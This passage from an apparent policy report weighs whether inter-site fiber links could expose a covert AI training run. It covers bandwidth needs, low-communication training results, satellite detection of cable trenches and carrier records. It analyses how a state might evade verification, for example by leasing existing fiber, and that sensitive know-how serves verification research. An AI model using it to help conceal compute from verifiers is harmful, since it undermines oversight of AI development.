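A state that hides a training run would probably work at a much smaller scale. For a model with one trillion parameters, the gradient is 16 terabits. To exchange it within Epoch AI's limit of 250 milliseconds, the sites need 64 terabits per second in each direction. That is 1.25 times the capacity of a fully lit fiber pair, so two pairs would be enough. Over a 1,000-km link, light takes 5 milliseconds one way, which raises the requirement to about 65 terabits per second.

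This is an illustration, and it depends heavily on step time. The next table shows the range for a trillion parameters at 16 bits.

| Step time | Link speed if the exchange adds 5% | Fully lit pairs | Link speed if the exchange overlaps the whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 160 Tb/s | 4 | 8 Tb/s |
| 5 seconds | 64 Tb/s | 2 | 3.2 Tb/s |
| 10 seconds | 32 Tb/s | 1 | 1.6 Tb/s |
| 20 seconds | 16 Tb/s | 1 | 0.8 Tb/s |

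For a given model and batch, step time falls as the number of chips rises. DeepSeek V3, a rough guide to what is realistic, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active per token. Training takes around six operations per active parameter for each token, so a batch of 63 million tokens needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Two sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, running at 30% of peak, would finish a step in a little over 2 seconds. Under the 5% rule, they would need about 92 terabits per second, which again takes two fiber pairs. With a tenth as many chips, each step would take about 23 seconds and the link would need less than a fifth of one pair.

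A smaller covert run needs less bandwidth between sites, even if the model stays the same size. Sites small enough to evade other detection methods also leave less evidence in their fiber links.

Epoch AI's 120-pair network would take more than 40% of a 288-pair cable, and on many routes the owner wouldn't have that many pairs to spare. The network would probably need new cable, and therefore new trenches that a verifier might see in satellite images. Two pairs would take under 1% of such a cable, and a carrier could supply them from spare strands without digging, except perhaps at the ends.

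Cost also gives the operators of small sites good reason to use fiber that is already in the ground. Burying a new cable over 500 km would cost about $27 million at Epoch AI's rate. Building two 10-megawatt data centers would cost about $180 million, at the roughly $9 million per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes. A new cable would therefore add about 15% to the cost of the two sites, compared with a fraction of a percent for a 10-gigawatt network.

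### What developers have built and tested

Several companies have trained models across more than one building, and a few report doing so over much longer distances. The evidence is good for large runs over short distances and much weaker for long distances.

Meta has published the most detail. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, write that it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs across several. Each building holds some of the data-parallel copies of the model, and 11.3% of all traffic crosses between buildings. The links between buildings have between an eighth and a third of the capacity that the chips on either side could use. Assuming a plausible 30,000 GPUs per building, each with a 400-gigabit port, that would be 1.5 to 4 petabits per second. Meta therefore seems to have installed far more capacity than the minimum needed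 to exchange gradients.

These buildings are close together. Li and colleagues report that 99% of the data packets that cross between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, and light covers only about 17 km of fiber in that time. For longer distances they rely on simulations and a test bed, in which spools with up to 500 km of fiber connect clusters of GPUs. They switched off links between two clusters to imitate slower connections. The largest model in these tests had 40 billion parameters, and they used a simulator for runs of 100,000 GPUs. They write that Meta's next step is to connect regions that may be more than 200 km apart, because no single location can supply enough power.

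Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google had trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centers. They also wrote that Google was upgrading four sites with high-capacity fiber, three of them around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles from one another, and the fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. They expected the four to work as a single gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. Epoch AI believes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings near one another, though it inferred the number from an estimate of the computing involved. Kryś and colleagues say that OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, but caution that the companies haven't published the distances.

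The most relevant test of synchronous training over a long distance is Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. By the formula above, a model of that size needs 22 terabits per second to complete an exchange in 250 milliseconds, which is less than half the capacity of one fiber pair. Epoch AI describes the test in one sentence and gives neither the speed of the link nor the loss of efficiency. Some tests imitate distance with spooled fiber or added delay, as Meta's did, and it is unclear whether Nvidia's did too.

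Microsoft is building a dedicated network between its AI data centers, including a multi-gigawatt site in Wisconsin, and says it will use the network to train models across distant regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, said at its 2025 Build conference that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. It isn't clear whether he meant a single route or the whole network. Carrying that much on a single route would take about eight fully lit fiber pairs. That bandwidth is a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design calls for, but it is more than enough to train a trillion-parameter model.

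Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article on the website of a data center contractor, describes China's Future Network Test Facility, which began operating in December 2025. It connects data centers in 40 cities across about 2,000 km, using 55,000 km of optical links. Chinese media reported that the pooled sites reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Liu Yunjie, the project's chief director, said that each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network, and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

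Introl took these figures from press reports, mainly the *South China Morning Post*'s, and a search found no technical paper or measurements from the project. Only one transfer is described in enough detail to check. The project's engineers sent 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. The reports say this would take 699 days on the "regular internet," which implies a line of about 10 megabits per second. At 100 gigabits per second, the gradients of a 200-billion-parameter model would take 32 seconds to send, twice as long as the 16-second step. Either the training ran over much faster links, or the sites didn't exchange full gradients at every step. The reports show that China is interested in training across distant sites and has built a large network for research of this kind, but they are weak evidence for the 98% figure.

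### Training with fewer exchanges

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. All sites start with the same copy of the model. Each trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps and then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared copy with some momentum from earlier rounds, and start again from the updated copy. The momentum makes the model considerably better than simple averaging does.

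If sites exchange their changes every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data as in synchronous training. But each exchange is still the size of the whole model, so a site that waits for it needs a link as fast as in synchronous training to avoid a delay. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of this method, addresses this by dividing the model into fragments and sending them one at a time while the chips keep training.

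*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's newest version of DiLoCo. Earlier versions kept all sites in lockstep, so one slow or broken site delayed the rest. In the new one, each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a separate program running on ordinary processors merges whatever fragments of the model have arrived and sends back the result. Google's researchers divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step, which cuts traffic 24-fold. Rounding the numbers they sent from 16 bits to 4 raised a 2-billion-parameter model's error by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Together, 24 fragments and 4-bit numbers would cut traffic 96-fold.

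The resulting models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. In one comparison, Google's researchers trained 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 70.1 and 58.7 for the conventional model. After a further round of training, the results were more uneven, with the Decoupled DiLoCo model worse on a general knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and better on grade-school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The method also worked with a mix of two chip generations, which could help a state that has to use whatever chips it can get.

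The experiments were small, though, using on the order of a thousand chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The main result came from a simulation by Google's researchers of 1.2 million chips that often failed. The method kept 88% of the computing time productive, while the conventional method kept 58%. The researchers mainly wanted to keep a run going through breakdowns, and the reduction in bandwidth came from earlier versions of the method.

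*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, with 236 times less traffic than synchronous training and similar quality. The link speeds are plausible. If the model were split into 24 fragments, each would be about 8 gigabits at full 16-bit precision, which such links could send in 2 to 4 seconds.

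*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest low-communication run with a detailed public account, in which volunteers paid through a blockchain trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged parameter changes with the others. To save bandwidth, they sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position.

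These settings imply that each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round, compared with 288 gigabytes for the model's full list of changes at 32 bits per number. Lidin and colleagues describe this as more than 146-fold compression. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in the calculations above, it is about 73-fold. Exchanging changes only every 30 steps reduces the data sent by another factor of 30.

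The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. An earlier run over the internet, the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, had reached about 82%. Lidin and colleagues give link speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit the other figures. Downloading 2 gigabytes from each of 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, the download link would be 4 gigabits per second and the download would take close to the reported 70 seconds. Either way, each participant's downloads averaged only about a quarter of a gigabit per second over the whole run.

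Covenant-72B is roughly as good as conventionally trained models of its size from a few years earlier. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for the 65-billion-parameter K2 from the LLM360 project. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below both Llama 2 and K2 (84.3% and 82.9%, respectively). Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for differences in data or training recipes, so it can't isolate the effect of sparse communication. A controlled comparison at 72 billion parameters would require training the model twice.

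### The distance from frontier scale

Low-communication training runs have grown quickly. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that startups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters this way, and Covenant-72B followed within a year. Covenant-72B is still much smaller than the leading models, and Kimi K3 has 39 times as many parameters. Training it took around 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. It used about 160 chips, equivalent to perhaps 400 H100s, which is 4% of the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect other detection methods to start failing.

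Figures for a trillion-parameter model are therefore extrapolations. With Google's 24 fragments, 4-bit numbers and a 5-second step, each site would send 33 gigabits per second. With the Covenant settings, each would send about 1.5 gigabits per second. Both rates are within the range that carriers sell as a lit service.

It may not work as well, however. In Google's tests on small models, quality fell slightly when the number of separate groups rose from 8 to 16. Li and colleagues write that Meta considers only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, to avoid complicating the work of the people who tune and debug its models. Epoch AI thought training over the ordinary internet was unlikely to produce frontier models.

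By contrast, Google's researchers found that the method compares better with conventional training as models and training sets grow. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with it scored slightly lower on text benchmarks than a conventionally trained one when both were trained on 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1), and slightly higher when both were trained on 1.3 trillion (64.9 against 64.5). These differences are small, and a trend among small models may not continue for three more orders of magnitude. But a state that wants to hide a run has less reason than Meta to reject the method, because it might accept a somewhat worse model, or a run that takes 20% longer, in return for links that look ordinary.

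Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that splitting a large training run across sites reduces efficiency only slightly. Public results now support this for low-communication training of models with up to tens of billions of parameters, and for synchronous training at very large scale over short distances. Nobody has published a full account of a frontier-scale run over hundreds of kilometers.

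The gaps between data exchanges might also matter to a verifier analyzing traffic. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged data only about once every 38 minutes, but Kryś and colleagues think operators could disguise such patterns.

The table compares the ways of training a trillion-parameter model, with a 5-second step wherever sites have to exchange data.

| | One campus | Synchronous training over distance | Low-communication training |
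|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between sites | None | 3.2 to 64 Tb/s, depending on overlap | About 1.5 to 33 Gb/s (extrapolated) |
| Connection that would carry it | A 1 to 10 Gb/s line for the site's other traffic | One or two fiber pairs, probably dark fiber | A lit service |
| Largest public example | The usual method for large models | Meta's runs on 100,000+ GPUs, in buildings up to about 17 km apart | Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters over the internet |
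| Longest reported distance | Not applicable | 1,000 km (Nvidia); 2,000 km claimed in China | Between regions of the United States (Google), and over the internet |
| Reported or calculated loss | None | Up to 5% more time in Epoch AI's design | 5.5% of time idle in Covenant-72B and 18% in INTELLECT-1; effect on quality unclear at large scale |

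## What satellite images show of cable trenches and cable routes

Satellites can photograph cable trenches being dug, the marks left afterward and the small buildings that long routes need, but not the buried fiber cable itself, which is two or three centimeters thick and usually lies about a meter underground. A covert site's link produces these signs only if the operator needs new cable. A 10-gigabit line for a lone site, or one or two fiber pairs between cooperating sites, can often run through existing cable. Epoch AI's 120-pair network, with about 200 km between neighboring sites, would probably need new trenches.

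### How crews lay cable

The dimensions here are typical of ordinary construction and vary with the soil, the equipment and local rules.

Open trenching is the most visible way to lay cable. An excavator or chain trencher cuts a slot 30 to 60 cm wide, and the crew lays conduit or cable and refills the slot, usually within days. The machines, heaped soil and supply trucks disturb a strip 5 to 15 meters wide. In soft ground, crews often use a cable plow instead. A tracked vehicle pulls a blade through the soil and feeds the cable into the slit, which closes almost at once. This leaves hardly any trench, but the vehicle marks a strip 3 to 5 meters wide and can cover several kilometers a day.

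Where a route meets a river, highway or railway, crews bore underneath with a steerable drill and disturb the surface only at the pits at either end. In towns, carriers usually already have ducts under the streets, and a crew can push new cable through them from one manhole to the next. Crews can also hang cable on existing utility poles, and many high-voltage lines carry fiber inside the wire that protects them from lightning. A satellite image shows the towers but not whether that wire contains fiber.

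How long the marks last depends on the ground. In desert, vehicle tracks and refilled trenches can stay visible for decades. On farmland, the next plowing removes the surface trace, but crops above the disturbed soil may grow differently for years, which is also how archaeologists find ancient ditches from the air. In forest, the route stays visible because the cable's owner keeps a corridor clear of trees. Along a road, grass grows back within a year or so, and a patch in the asphalt lasts until the next resurfacing.

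### What the sensors can resolve

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The sharpest commercial images have a resolution of about 30 cm. Planet's satellites photograph most land nearly every day at about 3 meters, and the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free 10-meter images. A half-meter trench is under two pixels wide in the sharpest images, about a sixth of a pixel in Planet's and a twentieth in Sentinel-2's. The strip beside the trench is much wider, as the table shows.

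| What the crew leaves | Width on the ground | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trench, the cut itself | 0.3 to 0.6 m | 1 to 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Open trench, disturbed strip | 5 to 15 m | 17 to 50 | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Cable plow, disturbed strip | 3 to 5 m | 10 to 17 | 1 to 2 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Boring, pit at each end | 2 to 5 m | 7 to 17 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
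| Existing ducts or poles | Nothing new | None | None | None |

A line narrower than a pixel can still show up, because each pixel records the average brightness of the ground it covers. If fresh soil is 40% darker than its surroundings, a half-meter trench lowers the average brightness of a 10-meter pixel by 2%, and a 5-meter strip of fresh soil lowers it by 20%. If ordinary ground varies by 5% from one pixel to the next, the strip is easy to see but the trench alone is not.

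An analyst who knows the route can do better by averaging the pixels along it. Over a kilometer, or 100 pixels, this reduces the random variation to about 0.5%, which makes a 2% dip noticeable. Without knowing the route, the analyst would have to try every possible line. Some would look dark by chance, and many more because they follow a ditch or the edge of a field.

A line in a coarse image can also turn out to be something other than a cable trench. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide by a trained imagery analyst, includes a 10-meter-resolution image of a data center site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a dark line inside the site's outline. The analyst took the line as a sign of disturbed ground. A sharper image from a month later showed the beginnings of a paved road.

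A high-resolution satellite image covers about 30 square miles (78 square kilometers), according to *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021), so it would take more than 120,000 images to cover China once. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over the country would cost at least $144 million. A verifier would need several passes a year to catch trenches in farmland before they fade. But if the route were known, imaging a strip 1 km wide and 200 km long would cost $3,000 at the lowest price. Governments with their own satellites don't pay by the square kilometer, but the number of images they can take each day is limited.

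Clouds also block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, and analysts can compare two radar passes to find ground disturbed in between. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers.

### Amplifier sites

Long routes also need amplifier sites, which Nokia says are placed every 50 to 100 km. A typical site is a fenced prefabricated hut of perhaps 3 by 6 meters, with an air conditioner, a backup generator, a power connection and a track to the nearest road. The hut covers about 10 by 20 pixels in a satellite image with 30-cm resolution, but less than a fifth of one pixel at 10-meter resolution.

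Even in a sharp image, an amplifier hut resembles the equipment at the foot of a phone mast, a valve station on a pipeline or a signal hut beside a railway. The spacing of the huts is more distinctive than their appearance. A 500-km route needs between four and nine huts, so an analyst who finds one hut and a stretch of trench knows roughly how far along the route to look for the next. At the same spacing, each 200-km link in Epoch AI's ring of 23 data centers would need between one and three huts, or 23 to 69 for the whole ring. The huts would have to be larger than usual, because every fiber pair needs its own amplifiers.

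The huts mark a long-haul route, but ordinary telephone and internet traffic uses such routes too. If a covert site leased spare strands on an existing route, its signals would pass through huts that had stood for years. The operator would have to add equipment inside them, so a technician's van might appear, but the outside of the huts would probably not change.

### Trenches at China's missile fields

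Analysts have studied commercial satellite images for buried connections most carefully at China's new missile fields. In 2021, Decker Eveleth noticed rows of construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. He and Jeffrey Lewis counted 120 intercontinental missile silos under construction, about 3 km apart and spread over roughly 700 square miles. They also saw covered structures among the silos that they thought might be launch control facilities. Trenches, "presumably for communications cables," ran from each of these structures to ten silos.

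Eveleth found the silos by recognizing the shelters that crews had put up over the excavations, not by following the trenches. Analysts had already seen the same kind of shelter at a missile training area near Jilantai, hundreds of kilometers away. Warrick (2021), in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos*, gave the length of one shelter as 230 feet, which is about 23 pixels in Planet's 3-meter images. Lewis and Eveleth wrote that they could not have found the field without frequent, wide-area images of this kind. After they had located the silos, the trenches helped them work out which structures belonged together.

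They also missed early construction. At first they said work had begun after February 2021, but they later found work from March 2020 in older images. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021) dates the first 11 shelters at Yumen to between March and October 2020. These solid structures, each about the size of a large warehouse, had stood in open desert for at least eight months before the discovery became public. If outside analysts can overlook buildings that large, they can easily overlook a narrow trench.

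At Jilantai, the Federation of American Scientists' team saw markings that might come from buried command cables or from power lines. At Hami, a second missile field, they thought an underground cable connected a tunnel complex in the mountains to the silos. They also described structures elsewhere in China that were spaced like the silos but turned out, in sharper images, to be for wind turbines. They warned anyone looking for more sites to beware of seeing what they expected to see.

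A search found no public confirmation of what the trenches at Yumen contain. The evidence for the silos is much better. In December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded about 100 missiles across its three main silo fields.

*China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, a May 2026 Reuters investigation by Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, describes two octagon-shaped military installations in the desert about 140 and 230 km southwest of the Hami silos. Dirt roads and conduits run from the octagons to more than 80 concrete pads, which could serve mobile missile launchers, air defenses or electronic warfare units. Two of the analysts consulted, Hans Kristensen and Alexander Neill, said that the conduits may contain fiber-optic cables. The conduits could also carry power, either instead of fiber or alongside it. Satellite dishes and two large towers at the northern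 octagon suggest that some communications there go by radio.

Analysts had documented the octagons before, but Torode and colleagues were the first to report the extent of the network around them. The network covers thousands of square kilometers, according to Neill.

These cases suit the method about as well as any could. Empty desert has few water mains, farm drains or gas pipes to confuse with a communications trench, and the marks last. Ten lines running from one structure to ten identical ones are also unlikely to have an unrelated explanation. But the analysts began with sites they had already found by other means. Nobody has measured how often similar trenches lead to innocent sites, or how many buried links the analysts missed. The images show that a conduit connects two places, but not how many fiber pairs it holds or whether anyone uses them.

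### Buried lines in older intelligence work

Governments have sharper images than the public and have looked for buried lines for decades. The few public accounts suggest that their analysts also usually started with a known site or a tip.

In Spyscape's podcast episode *The Nuclear Superhighway*, former CIA officer James Olson described how satellite images helped the agency find a Soviet communications line in the 1970s. CIA listeners in Moscow had picked up stray signals from a microwave link between the Soviet Ministry of Defense and a nuclear weapons research center at Troitsk, outside the city, and heard people discuss a new, more secure system. Satellite images then showed trenching along a major highway toward Troitsk. Olson recalled that the CIA could see the conduit, the cable spools and manholes about every 50 yards. The agency concluded that the Soviets were laying a secret underground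 line and set out to tap it in an operation code-named CKTAW.

Olson took part in the operation, but he was recalling it decades later for an entertainment program, and the episode includes no images to check. If his account is right, the CIA knew both ends of the line and had heard that the line was planned before the agency saw any digging, so its analysts only had to examine the roads between Moscow and Troitsk. The construction was also heavier than most modern fiber work. Today, a cable route across open country may have access points several hundred meters or more apart, and a plow can lay the cable without leaving an open trench.

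Iraq is the only case a search found in which journalists described satellites tracking fiber work across a whole country. CBS News' *Iraq Bombing Results Mixed*, from February 2001, reported that spy satellites had tracked crews for months as they laid hundreds of miles of cable, and described the work as "easy to spot." American officials said Chinese technicians were installing the cable for Iraq's air defenses, which the officials considered a violation of United Nations sanctions. Nigel Vinson, a British military analyst, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the cable was meant to reduce the air defense sites' electronic emissions.

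American and British aircraft had attacked Iraq's air defense network a few days before the CBS story. CBS reported that they hit seven command bunkers and disrupted Iraq's plans to connect the network with fiber. In August, aircraft also struck a fiber-optic communications station 70 miles southeast of Baghdad, according to The Washington Post's *Allied warplanes attack Iraqi defenses* (2001). The United States therefore seems to have known the location of at least one important point in the network.

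It is unclear how much of this knowledge came from satellites. CBS gave no source for its statement about them. At a State Department briefing, reproduced in Scoop's *Is China helping Iraq build a missile defence system?* (2001), the spokesman Richard Boucher said Washington had raised reports of the fiber work with Beijing in January. He wouldn't describe the reports or confirm that Chinese workers were in Iraq. China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about such work. Boucher also said the February strikes were a response to Iraqi fire on allied aircraft, so the fiber may have influenced the choice of targets without causing the attack.

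Even if CBS was right, Iraq was a good place to look for cable trenches. Much of the country is open desert, allied aircraft patrolled large parts of it, and the cables connected air defense sites that the United States was already watching. An informant may also have told American officials about the foreign technicians before any analyst saw a trench.

Declassified American documents also record searches that failed. The CIA's *Determination of Communication Links Between Triad Sites* (1965) describes a photo analyst's search, made for the agency's antimissile specialists, for communication links among four Soviet sites around Moscow and among four similar sites at the Sary Shagan test range. The analyst saw no links around Moscow, even in the best photographs available. None were visible at Sary Shagan either, but the ground there was so scarred, and had so many poles and masts, that the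 analyst could neither confirm a link nor rule one out.

The sites may not yet have had links in 1965, or they may have used radio, so the analyst may not have missed anything. At Sary Shagan, the analyst knew exactly which sites to examine but still couldn't answer the question because of unrelated digging. A verifier would face the same problem in an industrial district, where crews dig for many reasons.

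Photo analysts did better on cleaner ground, when they were working out how known facilities were connected. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) examined reconnaissance images for American intelligence. Its memo *Communications Facilities at the Kapustin Yar SAM Test Range*, from about 1970, reports that land cables joined 13 facilities on a Soviet range for testing antiaircraft missiles. The memo doesn't explain how the analysts traced the cables, and they may have used other sources.

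A map of cable routes can help identify a site's purpose. In the CIA's *New Command and Control Silo, Serpukhov, USSR* (1980), analysts tried to determine the purpose of three unusual silos. They associated one at Kapustin Yar with the command of SS-20 nuclear missiles, mainly because cables connected it to two communications towers that they already associated with the SS-20. This kind of inference is called linking when applied to AI sites. The analysts did not associate the silo at Serpukhov with the SS-20, where they saw no sign of SS-20 activity.

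American analysts relied on other features to find Soviet command centers in the first place. In a report for the CIA, they described hardened antennas, built below ground level to survive an attack, as one of the main signs that had identified the centers.

### Automatic detection

In all of these cases, people inspected the images by eye. Searching an entire country would require software, but a literature search found no published error rates for software that detects cable trenches, or even buried pipelines, which leave a wider strip and should be easier to find.

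Automatic detection of data centers is still at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists' guide describes it as mostly conceptual, because developers would need many training images and a way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's 2025 classifier, the basis for Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit, is a first attempt. It detects data centers, so it doesn't show how well software would find their cables.

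A hypothetical example shows how low the error rate would have to be. Suppose a program divides China into 9.6 million 1 km squares and wrongly reports a trench in one of every 1,000 empty squares. A single pass would produce about 9,600 false alarms. A better program would remove those, but it would still report real trenches unrelated to AI. If crews dig for water, gas, power or rural broadband in one of every 200 squares each year, even a perfect detector would find 48,000 such trenches a year.

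The workload becomes manageable when the verifier already suspects two sites. A corridor 200 km long and 20 km wide contains 4,000 squares, so the same program would raise about four false alarms and find about 20 innocent trenches. An analyst could check them by hand in a few days and discard any trench that didn't line up with others to form a route between the two sites.

### Cable work at AI data centers

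Organizations that track AI data centers from above don't use fiber work to identify them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' guide adds the size of the main building and nearby offices, and recommends images with pixels of 50 cm or smaller. It says thick cables may be visible between a substation and the main building, but these carry power. Neither document discusses fiber trenches, manholes or amplifier sites.

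The omission makes sense because these researchers can estimate a site's power by counting its cooling fans, but could learn almost nothing about its size from a fiber trench. They also mostly study sites whose locations someone has already announced or reported. Epoch AI starts with news, company statements, databases and social media posts, and then looks for the building. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with one of Amazon's in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident while studying others nearby.

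The Federation of American Scientists' guide considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even large ones may look too generic and small ones can occupy existing buildings. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers a little under half of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Its researchers say that sites below 100 megawatts are a gap in the database and could add up to a significant amount of computing. They can analyze smaller sites once they know where to look. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or about 77,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could still hide a site of that size.

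Some sites lack the usual features. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI's researchers first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. An independent clue would help in such cases, but a trench leading to an unmarked building shows only that the building has a connection, not what the building is for.

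### When a new link would show

A covert site in open country, tens of kilometers from the nearest carrier, would probably need new cable, and a verifier could follow the strip of disturbed ground over it to the building. But a 10-megawatt site also needs a road and power, which usually leave larger and more permanent marks than a cable does. Clouds and infrequent images would hide all of these together, so an analyst who missed the building would likely miss the cable too. Looking for the cable would therefore raise the overall chance of detection by less than the cable's own detection rate suggests.

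Images of cable work are most useful for linking two suspected sites. If a new strip and a series of huts appeared between them while both were under construction, that would be reasonably good evidence that someone meant them to exchange a lot of data. The verifier could find this evidence later, because Planet and the European Space Agency keep their old images, which Lewis and Eveleth used to correct the starting date at Yumen. But carriers and cloud companies also build such routes for ordinary business, so the evidence would be stronger if no towns or other data centers lay along the way.

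Looking for cable trenches in satellite images would work better for a very large network than for the sites a verifier is most likely to have missed. Two small sites could lease what they need on an existing route, so the only new construction might be the last stretch of cable between each building and the carrier's network.

In a built-up area that stretch may be a few hundred meters, most of it through ducts. If the crew has to dig, the trench looks like those for water, sewers and power, which every new building needs at about the same time. Asphalt or landscaping covers them all within months. An analyst with daily 30-cm images might see the crew at work without being able to tell which pipe or cable it was laying. The verifier then has a better chance with permit records, since a crew usually needs a permit to dig up a public street.

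## What permits, carrier records and dark-fiber leases reveal

A new link creates several records, including digging permits. An operator who leases existing fiber strands may need no permit for most of the route, but still has to deal with a carrier and usually with equipment suppliers and technicians. Together, they know where the link starts and ends, how many strands it uses and who pays for it, but few of them know what it is for. A foreign verifier can see only a small part of their records.

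### Who learns of a dark-fiber purchase

In countries with private carriers, a company that wants two fiber pairs between buildings 200 km apart typically asks carriers for quotes, giving each one both addresses. Each carrier looks up the route in its inventory, a database of every cable, its strands and the customer on each strand. If the company asks three carriers, three sales departments know about the two buildings, though only one carrier gets the order.

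The chosen carrier probably has spare fiber for most of the distance and has to build only the last stretch at each end. To build there, it needs permission from whoever controls the ground, which may be private landowners, a road authority, a railway or a city, and each receives a drawing of the new route. In the United States, crews must also notify a call center before they dig, and the center alerts companies with pipes or cables nearby so they can mark their lines.

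Technicians then join the strands wherever one cable meets another. They test the finished path by sending pulses of light down it and timing the reflections, which gives the length of the path and the position of the joints. The carrier keeps the results on file. Meanwhile the customer buys the equipment that will light the fiber. The supplier needs a delivery address and learns the distance and capacity of the link, because the equipment has to suit both. If the route has amplifier sites, the customer also rents space and power in them.

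The link continues to generate records after it starts working. The customer pays a yearly maintenance fee, and when an excavator cuts the cable, the repair crew uses the carrier's diagrams to identify which customer each strand belongs to.

| Who | What they learn | Can outsiders usually see the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers that quote | Both addresses and the capacity wanted | No |
| Carrier that gets the order | Route, strands, price and the name on the lease | No, apart from totals in company accounts |
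| Landowners | Where new cable crosses their land | Sometimes, in land registries |
| Road, rail and city authorities | Route of new digging and the applicant's name | Often in the United States, less often elsewhere |
| Contractors | Location, cable type and dates | Only if the customer or carrier is a public body that invites bids |
| Equipment suppliers | Distance, capacity and delivery address | Partly, if the equipment crosses a border |
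| Repair crews | Where the cable runs and whom a cut affects | No |

A permit usually names the carrier or its contractor rather than the customer, so a city may know exactly where a cable runs without knowing who will use it. The name on the lease may not reveal much either. American data center developers often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with generic names, to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, so an obscure company name is a poor warning sign.

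### Long-term rights in contracts and company accounts

Customers who want dark fiber for many years often buy an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which lets them use particular strands for a fixed period, commonly about 20 years. The owner can't withdraw this right while the customer keeps to the contract. The customer typically pays most of the price upfront, plus a smaller yearly maintenance charge. The carrier still owns the cable, but the customer controls the strands almost as an owner would.

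Some of these contracts become public. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must file contracts important enough to matter to investors. Highway departments, universities and other public bodies also lease fiber, and many post their contracts or release them on request.

Most other IRUs appear in company accounts only as part of a total. Under international accounting rules, a customer that leases specific strands for years generally records them as an asset, while a customer that buys lit capacity usually reports only the fee. A company's accounts might therefore show that it has acquired network rights worth millions, which would be odd for a small property firm, for example. But the figure would cover a whole category of assets and wouldn't identify any link's endpoints. Many private companies and state agencies publish no such accounts. A search found no study of how many dark-fiber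 leases an outsider could identify from filings.

### Maps that outsiders have reconstructed

*InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known attempt to work out fiber routes from public documents. It mapped the long-haul conduits in the United States, the tubes or trenches that hold the cables. It counted a link as long-haul if it ran at least 30 miles, joined population centers of at least 100,000 people or was shared by at least two companies.

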